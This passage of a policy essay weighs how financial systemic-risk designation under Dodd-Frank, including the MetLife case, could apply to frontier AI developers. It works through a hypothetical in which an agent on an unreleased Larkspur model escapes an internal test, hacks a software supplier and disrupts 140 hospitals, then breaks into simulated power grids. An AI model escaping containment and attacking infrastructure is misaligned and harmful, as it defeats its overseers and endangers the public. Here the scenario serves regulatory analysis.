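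Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based on spending should become outdated more slowly, because the companies at the frontier change less quickly than their models. Congress could also set in law who is covered and leave the technical standards open. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting licensed outside assessors judge each very large developer's framework instead of writing detailed standards into law.

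### What a developer could shed

GE Capital earned its release by selling assets and cutting its short-term borrowing. It is much less clear what an AI developer could get rid of. When GE sold its loan books, the loans left its balance sheet and were spread among many buyers. A developer that sells a copy of a model's weights can keep its own copy, and each buyer gets the whole model and all of its danger. The developer's staff would also still know the methods behind the model. Mehta makes the general point that capability isn't a fixed quantity on a balance sheet that an accountant can audit.

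A developer might try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its research among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't find this very worrying, because regulators in other fields already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious.

A developer can more plausibly reduce what its models can affect. It could cut their access to outside networks, stop using them to run its own research, drop customers in critical industries, or delete the weights of a model it has never released. On Mehta's measure, halving both a model's independence and its reach would cut its score to a quarter. But Mehta warns that reach can expand quickly once a business connects the model to its other systems, so he would set a minimum score for very capable models. A developer could restore a model's network access in an afternoon, whereas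 GE Capital would have needed years to rebuild its loan book.

An exit would therefore have to depend on safeguards that inspectors can keep checking, but a developer that still has inspectors has not fully left designation, which makes exit a weaker reward. The record in finance also offers limited reassurance, since GlobalCapital's *Despite losing Sifi designation, AIG is still too big to fail* reports that the label led GE Capital to remake its business but seems to have left other firms mostly unaffected.

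A way out of designation may matter less than requirements that can be adjusted. The largest banks don't expect to leave strict supervision, but their requirements vary with the risks they take. Mehta would do something similar for AI, so that a developer could earn lighter requirements without leaving the regime. He would also relax requirements across the industry when progress slowed.

### A supervisor that knows the industry

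Roy Woodall, who held the Council's insurance seat, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife, and the Federal Reserve never finished writing standards for insurers. An AI law that put an existing regulator in charge of developers could also leave standards unfinished. Thomas argues that the SEC knows how to oversee private standards bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber and biological dangers, that the Energy Department has no culture of regulation, and that the Treasury is too far from the technology.

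Thomas would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates models. Mehta would also use the Center, and would have the department's export control bureau receive developers' reports. He notes that neither office can currently require developers to report incidents, and that the government narrowed the Center's focus in 2025 towards standards and innovation.

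Staff will be expensive. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A team of 100 would cost $100 million, nine times the Council's budget for fiscal year 2024. He doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much, which is one reason he prefers a private body funded by industry. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, also expects agencies to struggle to hire. He would like independent testers modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail, because he distrusts the example of credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate.

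Relying on experts risks bias toward the industry, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or used to. Insurance experts who doubted that policyholders would run may have been right, but an official too close to the industry would probably have reached the same conclusion. Mehta suggests waiting periods before officials can join a laboratory, public records of private meetings, and recusal for a laboratory's staff when its reports are under review.

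Mehta also warns that a government with inside access to AI laboratories might use it to spy on their work, demand secret back doors or punish companies that fall out of favour. This danger hardly came up in finance, where officials had little use for MetLife's confidential information, but a model that can break into computer networks would interest any intelligence service. His remedies include legal limits on how the government may use the information, judicial review of designations, and an expiry date after which the regime would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

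### What the label might do

Critics said from the start that designation would amount to a government guarantee. According to Insurance Journal, Sheila Bair, then head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, answered in May 2011 that a major criterion for designation was whether the government could liquidate a failing firm. Most designated firms seem to have found the label a burden, and GlobalCapital wrote that AIG's designation had always felt like a punishment.

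An AI developer might value designation more than financial firms have. Frazier, in *Is AI Too Big to Fail*, worries that AI labs will become so large and essential that the public ends up paying for their mistakes. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, compares OpenAI's ambitions with those of the British East India Company, which Britain propped up in the 1770s because the company was too important to lose. A company that wants to seem indispensable would welcome an official document calling it systemically important, which it could show to lenders and customers.

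Bair's answer would be harder to give about AI developers, because the Dodd-Frank power to wind up a failing financial company was not designed for them. Mehta adds that central banks can supply cash when other financial safeguards fail, but nothing comparable could contain a harmful AI system that had already spread.

Designation could also protect designated developers from competition. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that licensing or entry requirements may favour established companies. Designation is less of a barrier than a licence, because a newcomer can start work without it. But it could become a barrier if hospitals or government departments bought only from supervised developers.

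Still, if many businesses and public services come to depend on one developer, people will expect a rescue like AIG's whether or not an official has designated it, and leaving it off the list would only remove the supervision. Frazier proposes reducing that dependence by requiring public services to keep a way of working without AI and by encouraging more competition. Congress could also choose a plainer name for the status, such as "supervised developer".

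### An imagined designation

Suppose Congress creates an AI council and copies much of section 113. The council may designate a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research if losing control of its models "could pose a threat" to public safety. It must consider a list of factors and, as in Dodd-Frank, any other risk-related factors it "deems appropriate". In its guidance, the council promises to assess how prone a developer is to losing control of its models, and defines a threat as an incident that "would" kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

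In March, an agent running on an unreleased model from Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, escapes from an internal test. It breaks into a software supplier and shuts down appointment systems at 140 hospitals for two days. Nobody dies, and the damage comes to $300 million. In November the council designates Larkspur on the following record:

| Issue | What the council relied on |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accounts showing $3.1 billion of spending on AI research last year |
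| Vulnerability | The incident report, and a statement that all its factors measure how much harm a loss of control would do |
| Threat | Larkspur's models connect to the networks of 30 electricity companies; an outage at each would cost $400 million, or $12 billion in total |
| Cost | Nothing, because nobody has yet written the standards Larkspur would face |

#### Eligibility

Larkspur says that $2.3 billion of the spending paid for computers that serve its customers, leaving only $800 million for research. The council could rebut this with invoices and computing logs showing what each machine did. Larkspur's own past statements might be even more useful. If it had claimed the full $3.1 billion as research when applying for a tax credit, it would be in MetLife's position, whose lawyers had once certified that its foreign subsidiaries were financial. Larkspur would also have to raise the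 argument with the council first, because Collyer refused to consider points that MetLife had not made before it sued.

#### Vulnerability

The council has better evidence than the Financial Stability Oversight Council had, because Larkspur lost control of a model. It could still lose in court, because it wrote that all its factors measure harm. Judge Collyer found that a nearly identical statement by the Financial Stability Oversight Council was inconsistent with that body's guidance.

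The incident report would still be evidence, but only that Larkspur was vulnerable in March. By November Larkspur might have cut its test systems off from the internet, a step Lorica says OpenAI has taken in its own training. The council would need new tests, a comparison with other developers' safeguards, and a clear conclusion about how likely another escape is.

#### Threat

The $12 billion figure has the same fault as the unadjusted exposures in the MetLife decision. It is calculated as if every attack succeeds and no company can cope without its computers.

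Suppose instead that the council tests the model on 40 simulated electricity networks, and it breaks into 12 of them, or 30 percent. At that rate, it would break into nine of 30 companies. If two-thirds of those nine could keep the power on by hand, three would have outages, costing $1.2 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion threshold. Larkspur can challenge the evidence for each step.

The margin is thin, however. With only 40 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 18 and 45 percent, which puts the damage between roughly $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion. A judge who read "would" as strictly as Collyer did might not accept this estimate. If the guidance had defined a threat as an incident that "could" cause $1 billion of damage, the same estimate would probably be enough.

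#### Cost

Larkspur tells the AI council that supervision would cost it $150 million a year and take engineers away from security work, making another escape more likely. MetLife made the same kind of argument, and the Council lost in court on the cost issue partly because it never replied. The AI council could estimate a range of costs from what developers spend to comply with existing laws, and explain why inspections would improve security overall.

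The council would then have to weigh the cost against the benefit. If supervision halved the chance of a $1.2 billion incident, it would be worth $150 million a year only if the incident had at least a 25 percent chance of happening each year without it. The damage is large enough to count as a threat, but on these figures it may not justify designation. The council would need evidence of worse outcomes, including deaths, or a cheaper form of supervision.

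### Judges after *Loper Bright*

The law on judicial review has changed since Collyer's ruling. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, a judge had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. *Loper Bright* did not change the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" review of an agency's factual findings and policy judgments.

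In the MetLife case, the Council asked for *Chevron* deference to its view that the Act required neither an assessment of vulnerability nor an analysis of cost. It lost on both points, and a future council could not claim that deference.

In Larkspur's case, the judge would decide independently whether "AI research" includes computers that serve customers, but would still defer to the council's test results and damage estimates if it explained them properly. It is harder to predict whether the council would have to consider cost. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court recognised that Congress sometimes leaves a choice to an agency by using words such as "appropriate", so the council could argue that "deems appropriate" lets it decide whether cost matters. But the judge would decide how much freedom those words give, and Collyer read "appropriate" as a reason to require the council to consider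 cost.

The ruling also makes it riskier to change guidance often. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has defined a threat to financial stability in three different ways since 2012, and a judge now has little reason to give special weight to the current definition. Congress could avoid this in an AI law by defining the threat itself, but that definition could go out of date. It could also expressly authorise the council to define the threat by rule, which *Loper Bright* still allows, but then each new administration could change the definition.
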